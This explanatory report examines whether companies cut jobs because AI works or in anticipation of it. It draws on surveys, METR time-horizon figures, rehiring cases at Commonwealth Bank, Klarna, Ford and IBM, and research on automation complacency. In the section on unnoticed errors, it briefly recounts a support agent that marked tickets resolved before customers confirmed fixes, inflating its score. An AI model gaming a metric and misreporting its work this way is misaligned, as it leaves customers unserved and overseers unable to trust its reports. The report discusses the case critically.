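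If companies usually cut posts because AI had proven it could do the work, they would have the system in use before the cut, eliminate the posts whose tasks it had taken over, and still get the work done afterwards. Hewlett Packard Enterprise may partly fit this pattern. Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* reports that the company has deployed agents in its finance department that are already displacing workers. But when its finance chief justified cutting 2,500 jobs, 5 percent of the workforce, she spoke of "a leaner, faster, and more competitive organization", an explanation companies gave for job cuts long before AI. To judge how well the company fits, outsiders would need to know how many of the 2,500 jobs were in finance.

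The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*, reports that among those whose companies had piloted AI or other autonomous technology, 80 percent reported workforce reductions. Companies with high returns from the technology had reduced staff about as often as companies with small or negative returns. If managers were cutting jobs because AI had worked well, the companies with high returns should have cut more often.

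This is fairly good evidence that proven performance is not the main reason, but it has gaps. A company whose AI works well may grow and need its people for other tasks, which would hide a link between performance and cuts. The comparison also measures how many companies cut posts, not how deeply they cut. Helen Poitevin, one of the Gartner researchers, described the reductions as "a kind of one-time exercise by many in small amounts". A few companies with excellent systems could have made much larger cuts without changing the result.

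There is more direct evidence that companies act on expected performance, because executives say they do. Their forecasts have a poor record so far. In the McKinsey survey, the share of respondents who reported AI-related reductions was less than half the share who had expected them a year earlier. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* also reports that 43 percent now expect little or no change in the coming year and 10 percent expect AI to increase headcount. A better test would be to ask each company, at the time of the cut, what it expects the system to do and by when, and then check on that date.

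Investor pressure is a plausible motive for the cuts because companies are spending heavily on AI and have little profit to show for it. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37 percent of respondents said AI had contributed to operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Tim Walsh, the US head of the accounting firm KPMG, told Axios that most companies cannot yet see a return on the AI they deploy (Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026)). A layoff, by contrast, lowers costs within a quarter or two. Poitevin says that many chief executives use layoffs to show quick returns from AI.

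Most companies that cut posts in the hope of a higher share price don't get one. *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on US public companies in which the average share-price reaction to AI-related layoff announcements was close to zero, though shares in the payments company Block jumped. A weak reaction does not rule out investor pressure, since managers may be acting on a mistaken belief about investors, or investors may have already expected the cuts. It would help to compare listed companies with privately owned ones that use the same AI systems and have similar sales, but none of the surveys here does so.

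Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, shares the suspicion that AI is a convenient label. He said in February 2026 that there was "some AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and also some real displacement, and that he didn't know the proportions. Nobody else seems to know them either. The swings in the Challenger count suggest that companies choose which reason to give partly for presentation. But companies may also understate AI's role, because one that fears a public backlash has a motive to blame the economy for a cut that AI made possible. To tell an excuse from a cause, researchers would have to compare companies with the same fall in sales and see whether those with working AI systems cut more posts than those without.

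Together, the surveys suggest that companies usually cut posts because of what they expect AI to do rather than what it has been shown to do. This is mainly because so few companies report large cuts based on working systems, and because cuts do not track returns. It is unclear how much of the rest is due to investor pressure or to relabelling other cuts as AI-related.

### Hiring rules and budgets

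Some companies let teams hire only for work that AI cannot do. In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that teams must show why AI cannot do the work before they ask for more people. Later that month Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that a team would get new posts only if it could not automate more of its work.

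A rule like this reverses the burden of proof. Normally someone who wants to replace a clerk with software has to show that the software works, but under this rule a manager whose clerk has just left has to show that it doesn't. That is difficult because an agent can demonstrate in an afternoon that it processes ten invoices correctly, while its failures may take months to appear. The manager also has to argue from the tasks in the job description, so the request for a new clerk will leave out any informal checking the last one did.

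The rule also has a sensible purpose. Managers tend to ask for more people when they are busy, and having to try the software first may reveal that half the work was unnecessary. Whether the rule does more good than harm probably depends on what evidence it accepts that AI can or cannot do the work. Running the AI alongside staff for three months, with someone comparing the results, is a much better test than having it process ten invoices successfully.

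Budgeting itself puts pressure on companies to cut posts when they compare the price of an agent with a salary. An agent that costs $1,000 a month would look expensive next to other accounting software but cheap next to a clerk on the median US wage, about $4,100 a month. However, the company saves the salary only if it cuts the post. If the clerk stays, the company spends an extra $12,000 a year and has to recover that some other way, such as by using the agent to catch duplicate payments. A manager who has justified the purchase by the salary has therefore already committed to the cut, perhaps before the agent has processed any invoices.

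The price of an AI agent can also change after it has replaced a member of staff. Tinkoff and colleagues found that operating costs had begun to limit AI use at about one in five organisations. According to ITPro's *Enterprises keep cutting staff for AI* (2026), Gartner expects worldwide spending on AI agents to rise from $86.4 billion in 2025 to $206.6 billion in 2026 and $376.3 billion in 2027.

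Part of that money comes from payroll. Ma and his colleagues found that some companies began laying people off before they invested in AI, to free up capital. Angelo reports that Microsoft and Meta, which are spending heavily on data centres, have said they needed to reduce headcount to free up cash. The Next Web cites a Fortune report that 66 percent of chief executives were freezing hiring while they increased AI spending. When companies cut staff to fund data centres, AI is the reason for the layoffs, but it isn't necessarily doing the dismissed employees' work. In Poitevin's words, such reductions "may create budget room, but they do not create return". Counts of AI-attributed layoffs can't separate these cuts from layoffs in which AI takes over the work. The distinction matters for errors because, when jobs are cut to free up money, the remaining staff take on the work and have less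 time to check it.

### How reliably AI finishes long work

Companies that cut posts in anticipation are betting on how soon AI agents can do work as long and varied as a job. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress towards this with time horizons. It gives a system tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each. A system's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the length it completes four times out of five. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 percent horizon of about an hour and an 80 percent horizon of about 15 minutes. Newer systems manage much longer tasks, so these figures are now useful mainly for showing the gap between the two horizons.

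The 80 percent horizon is much shorter than the 50 percent horizon because a long task has more places to go wrong. Suppose an agent makes an unnoticed error in one step out of a hundred, and any such error ruins the result. It will complete a 69-step task half the time, since 0.99 to the 69th power is about 0.50. To succeed 80 percent of the time, it can attempt only 22 steps, about a third as many. METR measured a wider gap, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the system cannot do even some of the short ones.

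METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the logarithm of task length rises. If the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, the curve simplifies to

p = H / (H + t),

where p is the chance of success, H is the 50 percent horizon and t is the time a person needs for the task. Take an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, or two working days. By this formula it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of 4 hours, 95 percent on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99 percent on tasks of about 10 minutes. The last two values are extrapolations, and a real agent could do better or worse.

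An agent described as able to do two days' work would fail at half of the projects that take a person two days, but an executive who hears that description might conclude that it can replace someone who does such projects. The same agent could be very useful for processing invoices, which take a clerk a few minutes each. If it handles 200 invoices a day with 99 percent success, it still gets two wrong each day, and whether that is acceptable depends on whether anyone finds them.

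Software tasks with a clear test of success are also easier to score than most office work. The Remote Labor Index, published by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI in October 2025, uses 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Agents have improved since then, so the figure is only a baseline for those that companies can buy at the end of 2026. But AI systems were already completing many software tasks that took people an hour or more when the index launched, which shows how widely two measures can differ at the same time.

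A freelance project is still simpler than a post. A freelancer works from a brief and delivers a file, but a clerk also does informal checking that no brief covers. Even an AI that scored highly on whole projects would be untested on that part of the job.

The average executive predicts that employment will fall by 0.7 percent over three years, a drop small enough to fit almost any reading of the tests. In a survey reported by The Next Web, 48 percent of executives expected AI to shrink their teams over three years, but only 10 percent expected to replace a significant number of roles with agents. The tests cast more doubt on the decisions of companies that have already cut whole posts on the basis of a demonstration.

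### The case for cutting early

Companies have a reasonable argument for acting before AI is proven. A company that hires a clerk today takes on a cost that may last for years. If an agent can do the work in eighteen months, the company will have to dismiss a recently trained employee, pay severance, and explain the dismissal to the remaining staff. If it leaves the post empty and the agent doesn't work well enough, it can advertise the job again. If it waits, competitors that moved earlier will have had lower costs and more practice with the technology.

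The argument depends on how quickly reliability improves. METR estimated in its 2025 study that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, under the formula above, an agent that now completes a given task half the time needs two doublings, or about 14 months, to complete it 80 percent of the time. To reach 99 percent, its horizon must grow 99-fold, which takes between six and seven doublings, or nearly four years. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, the waits are about 8 months and a little over two years. A fast trend therefore supports leaving a post empty for a while if 80 percent is good enough and someone reviews the results, but it gives much less support for removing the reviewer as well.

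The argument also supports some cuts better than others. A company can usually wait for a clerk to leave before deciding whether to fill the post. Dismissing an experienced clerk in anticipation is harder to defend, because the company can reopen the post but may not get back the person who knew, for example, which supplier always sends its invoices twice. Some employers have already had to rehire for posts they cut.

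Early cuts may also make AI less useful to the remaining staff. Ma and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on the website Glassdoor, along with financial reports and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by US public companies over five years. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews overall, and those about job fears were the most negative. Sentiment towards AI fell sharply when companies announced AI-related layoffs. Firms whose employees felt better about AI were more productive, but managers' optimism, measured in about 10,000 transcripts of investor calls, had no significant relationship with productivity.

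Ma concludes that layoffs in the name of AI are self-defeating. The fall in sentiment after announcements is good evidence that layoffs change how staff feel. The claim that worse feelings lower productivity is based on a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since employees of a struggling company have reasons to feel worse about everything, including its software. People who write Glassdoor reviews may also be unhappier than their colleagues. It is still plausible that a clerk who expects to be replaced will put less effort into correcting the agent or reporting which checks it lacks.

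Cutting a post before an AI agent has proved it can do the work makes financial sense only if the agent is likely enough to succeed. In an invented example, a clerk costs $50,000 a year and an agent $10,000. If the agent works, cutting the post now saves $40,000 over the year. If it doesn't, the company still saves the $40,000 but loses $70,000 through wrong payments, late fees and colleagues' time, and spends $20,000 on finding and training a new clerk. That leaves it $50,000 worse off. Cutting the post therefore saves money on average only if the chance that the agent works is above 50 / (40 + 50), or about 56 percent. A company whose errors cost less could reasonably accept worse odds.

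Of these figures, a company is least likely to know the $70,000, because its accounts show late fees but not overpayments that no supplier reports. If it sees only $30,000 of the damage, it will believe that a failed cut costs $10,000 in total and that a 20 percent chance of success is enough to justify the next one.

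## What happened when companies replaced staff with AI and then reversed the decision?

Some companies have publicly found that they cut staff too early. Articles often list Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the payments company Klarna, the carmaker Ford and IBM together as firms that replaced people with AI and then wanted them back. Only Commonwealth Bank restored the posts it had cut. The other three mostly hired new people or hired for different work, and it isn't clear that anyone at Ford had lost a job to AI.

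### Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that 45 of these were customer service roles, which the bank planned to replace with a voice bot that answers incoming calls. The bank judged these roles by call volume. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles*.

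The staff answering the phones disagreed. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* describes rising call volumes, offers of overtime, and team leaders who had to take calls themselves. The union says the bank would not disclose its call figures, so the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The union had an interest in describing events this way, but the bank conceded the main point, reversing the cuts on 21 August and apologising. Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error* quotes a spokesperson saying that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payout.

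The bank's figure of 2,000 may have been correct. If the bot took over 2,000 calls a week while customers made 3,000 more for unrelated reasons, staff would face 1,000 more calls than before, even though the bot had done what the bank claimed. To decide how many staff it needs, a bank has to count the calls that still reach them, for long enough to tell a busy month from a trend. According to the union, management admitted that it had not properly considered that the increase would continue for months. Thubron writes in *More companies are rehiring workers they replaced with AI* that the bot's poor performance caused the extra calls, but neither the bank's statement nor the union's account supports that.

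The bank has since handed more of its customer service to AI. Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts* reports that by May 2026 the bank's chatbot, Hey CommBank, resolved almost nine in ten conversations without an employee. It is hard to tell how much of that is new. When Commonwealth Bank (2024) announced the technology, it said that its existing messaging platform could not answer 10 percent of enquiries, which implies that the platform could already answer the other 90 percent. The two figures measure different things, though, because a customer can receive an answer and still need an employee.

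### Klarna

Klarna said in 2024 that a chatbot built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. Most of the people whose work it took over were not Klarna employees. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg interview with chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski, mentions "the few thousand human agents" Klarna used through outsourcing firms. Klarna also stopped hiring for more than a year, and its own workforce shrank from about 5,500 to below 3,000 between 2022 and 2025, largely because it did not replace people who left, according to Computer Weekly.

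Klarna's chatbot was a success by the company's published measures. According to *Klarna*, a customer story on the website of its supplier, OpenAI, the chatbot handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total. Customers were as satisfied as with human agents, repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, and the average errand took under 2 minutes instead of 11. Yet in May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna had claimed in its report for the first quarter of 2025 that customer satisfaction had not dropped.

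An average can hide this kind of loss. In an invented example, a chatbot scores 90 out of 100 on easy questions and 50 on hard ones, while human agents score 85 and 75. If 80% of the chatbot's questions are easy and 70% of the agents' questions are hard, the chatbot averages 82 and the agents average 78. The chatbot has the higher average, but a customer with a hard question is much worse off with it. In *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, March (2025) reports that Siemiatkowski described a similar pattern. He said AI often handled basic tasks such as checking a payment more efficiently, while customers with complex problems were usually happier with a skilled agent. He also conceded that Klarna's phone menus and help pages had not been especially good before, so some of the improvement might have been possible without a chatbot.

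Siemiatkowski did not explain how he learned of the lower quality. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told CX Dive that customers had complained that the chatbot gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024 and found that it recited the documentation accurately, then quickly passed him on to a person (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*).

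Klarna's reversal was much smaller than the headlines suggested. It began with a pilot of two freelance customer service agents, who could work from home and choose their hours. Klarna hoped to eventually replace its outsourced agents with similar freelancers, and promised that customers could always reach a person. Outside customer service, it continued to leave posts unfilled, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first".

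In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. CX Dive reports that customer service and operations still cost Klarna $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. That is a 19 percent rise, but active users grew by 32 percent, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth. The saving looks real, though far smaller than a company might expect after automating two thirds of its conversations.

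### Ford and IBM

Ford announced in June 2026 that its AI tools for quality control had fallen short, and that over three years it had brought in or promoted 350 veteran engineers. Some had previously worked for Ford and others for its suppliers. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* notes that Ford has not said it dismissed all of these people because of AI, so the case doesn't show that Ford cut 350 posts and then restored them. It is also unclear what measure had led Ford to rely on the tools.

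Ford has been more open about what went wrong. Charles Poon, its vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said that AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it" and that the company had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Thubron reports that much of what those engineers knew was never written down, so it was missing from the training data. The gap became visible when the automated systems could not fix some faults. The veteran engineers now look for defects, investigate problems and teach younger colleagues.

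Ford came first among mainstream brands in JD Power's Initial Quality Study that June, its best result in 16 years. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said lower warranty and recall costs were saving hundreds of millions of dollars. These gains may not be due entirely to the engineers, since a carmaker changes many things in three years. Ford still uses AI in quality control and says the technology, combined with its engineers' expertise, contributed to the improvement.

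IBM's change of course had little to do with a failed system. Its assistant AskHR answers employees' human resources questions and resolves 94 percent of the routine ones, according to IBTimes UK. The other 6 percent, which include cases that call for ethical judgement, go to a person. Information Age's article on the bank's reversal says that IBM replaced much of its human resources division with AI and then rehired staff. In February 2026, IBM announced a broader plan to triple entry-level hiring across its US business that year, for work that Thubron describes as human judgement, contact with customers and oversight of AI systems. Nickle LaMoreaux, its head of human resources, worried that without new entrants there would be "no pipeline" of experienced people in three to five years. Neither article shows that IBM restored the posts whose work AskHR had taken over.

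The 94 percent figure can also overstate how many jobs the assistant could replace. Suppose employees ask 10,000 questions a month, and a routine answer takes a person 5 minutes while each of the remaining 600 takes an hour. The 9,400 routine questions would then need about 783 hours of work and the hard ones 600, so an assistant that resolves 94 percent of the questions would remove only 57 percent of the hours. A company that cut its department by 94 percent would have a serious backlog within weeks.

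### What the missing staff had supplied

The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed about 2,000 US hiring managers and asked those who had cut a role because of AI and later restored it why they had brought it back. Forty percent of this group cited institutional knowledge or context that AI could not replace, 38 percent had needed more human oversight or quality control than expected, and 35 percent had seen smaller productivity gains than they had hoped for. Managers could evidently give more than one reason.

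Ford fits the first two reasons well. Its engineers knew from earlier models which parts tended to fail, and their job was to check quality. At Klarna, human agents could deal with exceptions, although Siemiatkowski complained that many of the outsourced agents had followed rigid templates and knew little about the product. If he was right, Klarna was already short of capable agents before it introduced the chatbot, and the new hiring was partly meant to fix that older problem.

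Commonwealth Bank is different because its problem was having too few people for the number of calls. Nothing in the public record suggests that the bot lacked special knowledge. The staff knew from their own work that calls were increasing, and they could press the point because they were still employed and had a union. A company that cuts staff on the same day it announces the cut loses that source of information.

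Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, argues that organisations often transfer work to AI before they fully understand how it gets done, according to IBTimes UK. The survey answers are consistent with this, but one would also expect managers to give a staffing firm such answers, since it is more comfortable to say they needed the context than to admit they didn't test the software. In finance, 44 percent of managers said they had rehired after an AI cut, the highest share of any sector.

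### How often companies rehire

Most claims about a wave of rehiring go back to four surveys and one set of employment records. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* describes a poll by the outplacement firm Careerminds, and SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes one by SHL, which sells staff assessments. IBTimes UK and Thubron both report surveys by Robert Half and by Orgvue, a workforce analytics firm. The records come from the workplace platform Visier, which shared its analysis with Axios for *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking*. All five companies sell employers services for hiring, managing or dismissing people, and could gain if employers believe layoffs need more care.

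| Sponsor | Who or what it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | About 2,000 US hiring managers | 32% had cut a role because of AI and later rehired for it |
| Orgvue | Business leaders, 39% of whom had made staff redundant because of AI | 55% of that 39% said they had made wrong decisions |
| Careerminds | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past 12 months | 68% had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles |
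| SHL | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 19% (US) and 13% (UK) said AI had replaced them and the employer had asked them back |
| Visier | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 companies | 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the same employer |

Journalists sometimes report the same percentage with different denominators. IBTimes UK's article on layoffs that backfired first describes Robert Half's 32 percent as a share of the managers who had cut a job because of AI. Later in that article, and in the site's other one, it is a share of all the managers surveyed, and Thubron also gives it that way. If that is right, at least 32 percent of the managers had cut a role because of AI, which is surprisingly high given that the Census Bureau's working paper found AI-related decreases in only 2 percent of firms. Hiring managers are concentrated in large companies, and a manager can cut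 one role while the firm grows, but this probably explains only part of the difference.

The figure in the claim that "55 percent of employers regret AI layoffs" comes from Orgvue's survey, though it is often attributed to Forrester. In 2025, Forrester predicted that companies would quietly reverse roughly half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. The two figures are easily confused because both are close to half and concern doubts about layoffs. The usual wording also overstates Orgvue's result. The 55 percent applies only to leaders who had made AI redundancies, so it amounts to about 21 percent of everyone surveyed. In Thubron's wording, those leaders admitted that "wrong decisions about those redundancies were made". An executive could agree with that because the wrong people were let go, without regretting the number of posts cut.

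SHL's result cannot be right if taken literally. About 160 million people in the United States have jobs, and 19 percent of them is roughly 30 million. Challenger counted 142,393 AI-attributed job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. That count covers only one year and leaves out many quiet departures, but these omissions cannot plausibly explain a 200-fold difference. Many respondents may have counted a change of duties or a lapsed contract as being "replaced by AI", or answered carelessly. SHL also asked about invitations to return, which people can decline. Only 8 percent of those who said AI had replaced them would refuse under any circumstances, though 51 percent would want a substantial pay rise.

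Visier's 5.3 percent and Robert Half's 32 percent are easier to reconcile, because Visier's figure is a share of dismissed employees and Robert Half's is a share of managers. A manager whose company dismissed fifty employees and took one back can answer "yes" to Robert Half, while Visier would record a rehiring rate of 2 percent. If each dismissed employee independently has a 5.3 percent chance of returning, a company that dismisses seven people has a chance of 1 − 0.947⁷, or about 32 percent, of taking back at least one. The match with Robert Half's figure is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that both figures could be accurate.

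In the Careerminds survey, 32.7 percent of respondents had rehired for between a quarter and a half of the roles they had cut, and 35.6 percent for more than half. Even if each restored the fewest roles its answer allows and the other respondents restored none, the average would be 26 percent of roles, about five times Visier's rate, so here a difference in units can't explain the gap. Some of it must come from companies filling old roles with new people, whom Visier does not count as rehires. Visier's records also include layoffs that had nothing to do with AI, and because they cover past layoffs, they may have missed the newest cases. Visier's rehire rate had been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent rise that the company's Andrea Derler could not explain.

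Online surveys probably also exaggerate. Yotzov and colleagues warned that impostors can dominate paid surveys of executives, and a questionnaire about regretted layoffs is likely to attract people who have regrets to report. None of the surveys distinguishes companies that rehired because AI failed from those that rehired because sales recovered. Kathy Ross of Gartner says that broader economic conditions influenced most recent workforce reductions, and a company that cut jobs because of weak demand will hire again when demand returns, regardless of how well its AI works.

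Visier's figure is the best available estimate of the share of dismissed people who get their jobs back, because it comes from records and covers many employers. It probably understates how often companies go back to having people do the work. Measuring that accurately would require matching AI-attributed cuts to later payrolls role by role, and nobody appears to have done this.

### The rehiring forecasts in late 2026

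Forrester's prediction is hard to check because Thubron's report of it gives no deadline, and a reversal that happens "quietly" leaves no public trace. Gartner has made two forecasts. The earlier one, reported by IBTimes UK, is that by 2027 half of all employers that attributed job cuts to AI will be hiring again for much the same work, often under a different job title. *Companies that made 'too deep' AI cuts warned of costly rehires* (Tilo, 2026) reports the second, from September 2026, which is that 30 percent of the employees whom AI replaced will "need to be rehired" by 2029, often at a much higher cost. Tori Paulman of Gartner put the share for large enterprises closer to 40 percent.

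The two forecasts can't be compared directly, because one counts companies and the other counts employees. According to the Careerminds survey, more than half of companies have already rehired, so the earlier forecast came true early. According to Visier's records, the share of people who return would have to grow almost sixfold to reach 30 percent. Thirty percent of the AI-attributed job cuts that US employers announced in the first eleven months of 2026 would be about 43,000 rehires, but there is no count of actual rehires to compare with that figure. Gartner's phrase "need to be rehired" also makes the forecast harder to disprove, because a company may need people and still not hire them. As of late 2026, neither forecast has failed, but neither is good evidence that companies are reversing their cuts.

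### Better models, and cuts that have lasted

These reversals may reflect the limits of older technology. Klarna launched its chatbot in 2024, Commonwealth Bank made its mistake in mid-2025, and much of Ford's experience predates both. The Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July, says that until recently generative AI was not good enough to make much difference to call centres, and that companies are now using it more widely because it has improved and because executives are under pressure to show they embrace it.

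The objection is strongest where the system couldn't do the task. A 2026 model can probably answer many of the complicated questions that Klarna's first chatbot could not, and the 35 percent of Robert Half's rehiring managers who were disappointed by productivity might be less so today. The objection is much weaker for Commonwealth Bank, which misjudged how many calls its staff would have to take. A better bot would have reduced the calls further, but the bank could still have cut too many jobs by ignoring the trend. Ford's problem lies in between. A stronger model trained on the same incomplete records would still lack what the engineers never wrote down, although a company could use it to interview them before they retire. At IBM, better AI makes LaMoreaux's worry more pressing, because the more entry-level work a system does, the fewer people learn the trade by doing it.

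Several substitutions have lasted, mostly in customer service. Microsoft's support workforce, including contractors, has fallen from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years, according to a person the Los Angeles Times describes as familiar with the operations. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's sales and service operations, says AI saves the company about $750 million a year in customer service. That would be $75,000 for each of the 10,000 lost jobs, which seems high for a workforce that includes contractors, so some of the saving probably comes from elsewhere. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells the software. Still, it has kept the smaller workforce, with people handling complex problems, and shows no sign of reversing the cut.

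After AI had reduced its call volume by about two thirds, Brink's Home Security halved its call centre workforce from about 800 to 400, mainly by not replacing people who left and by moving some staff to other divisions. If it had cut staff in proportion to calls, about 270 would have remained. It's plausible that the remaining calls were the longer ones, as in the AskHR example, and that Brink's avoided Commonwealth Bank's mistake by cutting fewer posts than the drop in calls seemed to allow.

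Klarna's staff cuts have also lasted, at least among its own employees. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* reports that the company had half as many employees in early 2026 as at the start of 2022, and that it had made its first quarterly profit since listing its shares, $17 million. Revenue had grown by 44 percent over the year, so the profit doesn't prove that the chatbot worked. But that growth would have been harder to achieve if Klarna had badly damaged its service.

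Other cuts are too new to judge. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that Uber had cut 10 percent of the jobs in its customer service operations, and the tax service 1-800Accountant expects to halve its spending on outsourced staff next tax season and use the saving to hire accountants. About half of the respondents in the Careerminds poll had rehired within six months, which suggests that a cut's surviving its first year is some evidence that it will last. But the poll included only people who had made layoffs in the previous 12 months, so it would mostly have missed later reversals. Of the respondents, 21.4 percent said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, and 66.1 percent said it had done so for only some of the roles.

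The cuts that lasted cover routine customer service requests, such as account balances and changed bookings, and the companies kept people for the rest. Failures in customer service are also easier to notice, because customers usually get in touch again if their problem isn't solved. Success there is therefore weak evidence that a company can safely remove its invoice clerks, since overpaid suppliers are less likely to report the mistake.

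Commonwealth Bank has since made a larger cut than the one it reversed. According to people familiar with the work, it has shed hundreds of workers from its chat support line as AI took over more conversations, and one of them put the saving at tens of millions of dollars a year. Many of those workers were contractors at a call centre outside Johannesburg run by the outsourcing company Nutun. The bank says it added more than 140 roles at its Australian call centres in the six months to late July 2026. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, wrote in May 2026 that "some work will be done by smaller teams", according to The Straits Times' *Top Australia bank CEO says AI will mean smaller teams*. Not every cut at the bank is due to AI. Of about 120 roles it eliminated in April, the union described six as "impacted by automation", according to The Business Times' *Australia's biggest bank to cut 120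 more jobs amid AI push*.

The chat cuts may have lasted because the chatbot is much better than the 2025 voice bot. They may also have lasted because nobody could challenge them. The 45 employees in Australia could see the call queue, and their union could take the bank to a tribunal, but a contractor in Johannesburg whose client needs fewer people can do little except look for other work. Those contractors no longer read the conversations, so they wouldn't notice if the chatbot gave some customers wrong answers that sound right.

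## Why do errors go unnoticed after work is handed to AI?

Informal checking ends when the people who did it leave or no longer see the work. Suppose a call centre worker takes three calls in one morning about a discount code that fails at checkout, and mentions it to someone on the web team. A chatbot handling the same complaints can give each customer an apology and a working code, but the fault stays on the website because nothing links the three conversations. Ford's trouble with automated quality control is the best evidence so far that losing these informal checks matters.

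If someone still reviews the output, they tend to check it less carefully when it is usually right. An employee who has checked 300 translated food labels without finding a mistake will probably skim the next one. They will see that the label is in Spanish, but may miss that the allergy warning leaves out peanuts. Researchers had studied this tendency, called automation complacency, for decades before chatbots, and Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that a system's apparent success encourages people to defer to it instead of looking for independent evidence. Skimming is often sensible, because checking takes time and many mistakes do little harm. But a reviewer who skims learns only how often the output looks right, and may keep skimming when much of it is wrong.

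A company can also record an error as a success. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong deadline for a refund, the customer may thank it and leave, and the company records a resolved ticket. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases a Reddit user whose team measured a support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Its score improved, so a manager who looked only at the score would have seen no reason to investigate.

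AI can produce more work than anyone has time to read. If two lawyers can properly read 20 contracts a day and an agent drafts 100, the lawyers can either give each draft a fifth of the usual time or leave 80 unread. Agents also generate plans and intermediate steps, which add to the load. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who have to approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve.

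Finally, people can lose the skill to judge the work. A bookkeeper who has not reconciled an account by hand for three years may find it hard to tell whether an agent's odd adjustment is a mistake, and a trainee who has never done it may not notice that the adjustment is odd. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" in 1983. As an automated system does more, its operators lose skill and awareness of what is going on, which leaves them less prepared when they have to intervene.

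These causes can reinforce one another. A reviewer with too many drafts skims them, and after two years of skimming may no longer be able to spot mistakes, even with enough time to read carefully.

### Hidden defects in code that passed its checks

Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people review an agent's work when nothing warns them of a fault. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks for software a gym might use. In each task, an AI coding agent wrote one function, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it with other inputs or question the agent before submitting it. The code had to pass an automatic check, but the instructions said this check covered only basic functionality.

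Each participant received correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed the automatic check in two, and code with a hidden defect in two. One hidden defect made a billing function ignore refunds, so a member who had paid $50 and got it back still had a total of $50. Another left members off a class list if they had already checked in to a different class. The code passed the check in both cases.

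Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39 percent. That is close to the managers' 41 percent in the ALEX-3 experiment, though the tasks were very different. The share also depended heavily on the defect. Nine of 12 participants fixed the billing function, but only one fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. A different set of planted defects could easily have produced an average of 20 or 60 percent.

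Most of the misses came from people who had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check. The 43 missed defects break down as follows.

| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
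| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

More than half of the misses came after general checking. To find the billing defect by testing, participants had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero, so they had to think of refunds. Someone who has dealt with members' bills for years would probably think of them at once. A company can therefore keep a review step and still lose much of its value if the remaining reviewer doesn't know what usually goes wrong.

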